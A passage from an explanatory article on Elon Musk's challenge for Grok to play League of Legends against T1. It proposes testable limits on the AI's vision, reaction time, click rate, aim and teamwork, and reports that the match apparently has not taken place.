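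It is also unclear how one model would play as a team of five. In *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*, TweakTown could only presume that there would be five computers and five cameras. The table gives suggested testable versions of the announced terms, plus two terms that the announcement omits.

| Term | What it leaves open | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, 20/20 vision | Frame rate, and how much of the screen is sharp at once | One camera per player. Only a small area is sharp, and it moves no faster than a professional's gaze |
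| Reaction latency | Mean or minimum, which humans, and where the timing starts and ends | For each kind of event, software outside the model draws a delay at random from professionals' delays, timed from the change on the monitor to the input in the game |
| Click rate | Period, and whether keys count | Clicks and keys both count. Each player has two token buckets, set from professionals' rates in fights |
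| Aim (omitted) | Everything | At any given speed and distance, clicks scatter at least as much as a professional's |
| Teamwork (omitted) | Whether one model controls all five characters | Five separate copies, which communicate only by speech |

T1's practice games could supply most of the human data. Riot could record every input on its servers and run the limiter, so nobody would have to rely on xAI's account. Before the match, xAI could have copies of the model play one another with the limits halved, unchanged and doubled, and publish the win rates. The organisers should also agree on how much practice the model may have, since Musk said Grok 5 would learn games by reading the instructions and experimenting.

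The match doesn't appear to have taken place. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported soon after the challenge that xAI was expected to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but no report of the match seems to have appeared by early November. GameK's *Biểu cảm của Faker chiếm trọn spotlight sau trận thua của T1* (2026) reports that T1 lost to the Chinese team BLG at the 2026 World Championship, so "the best human team" may no longer be T1.
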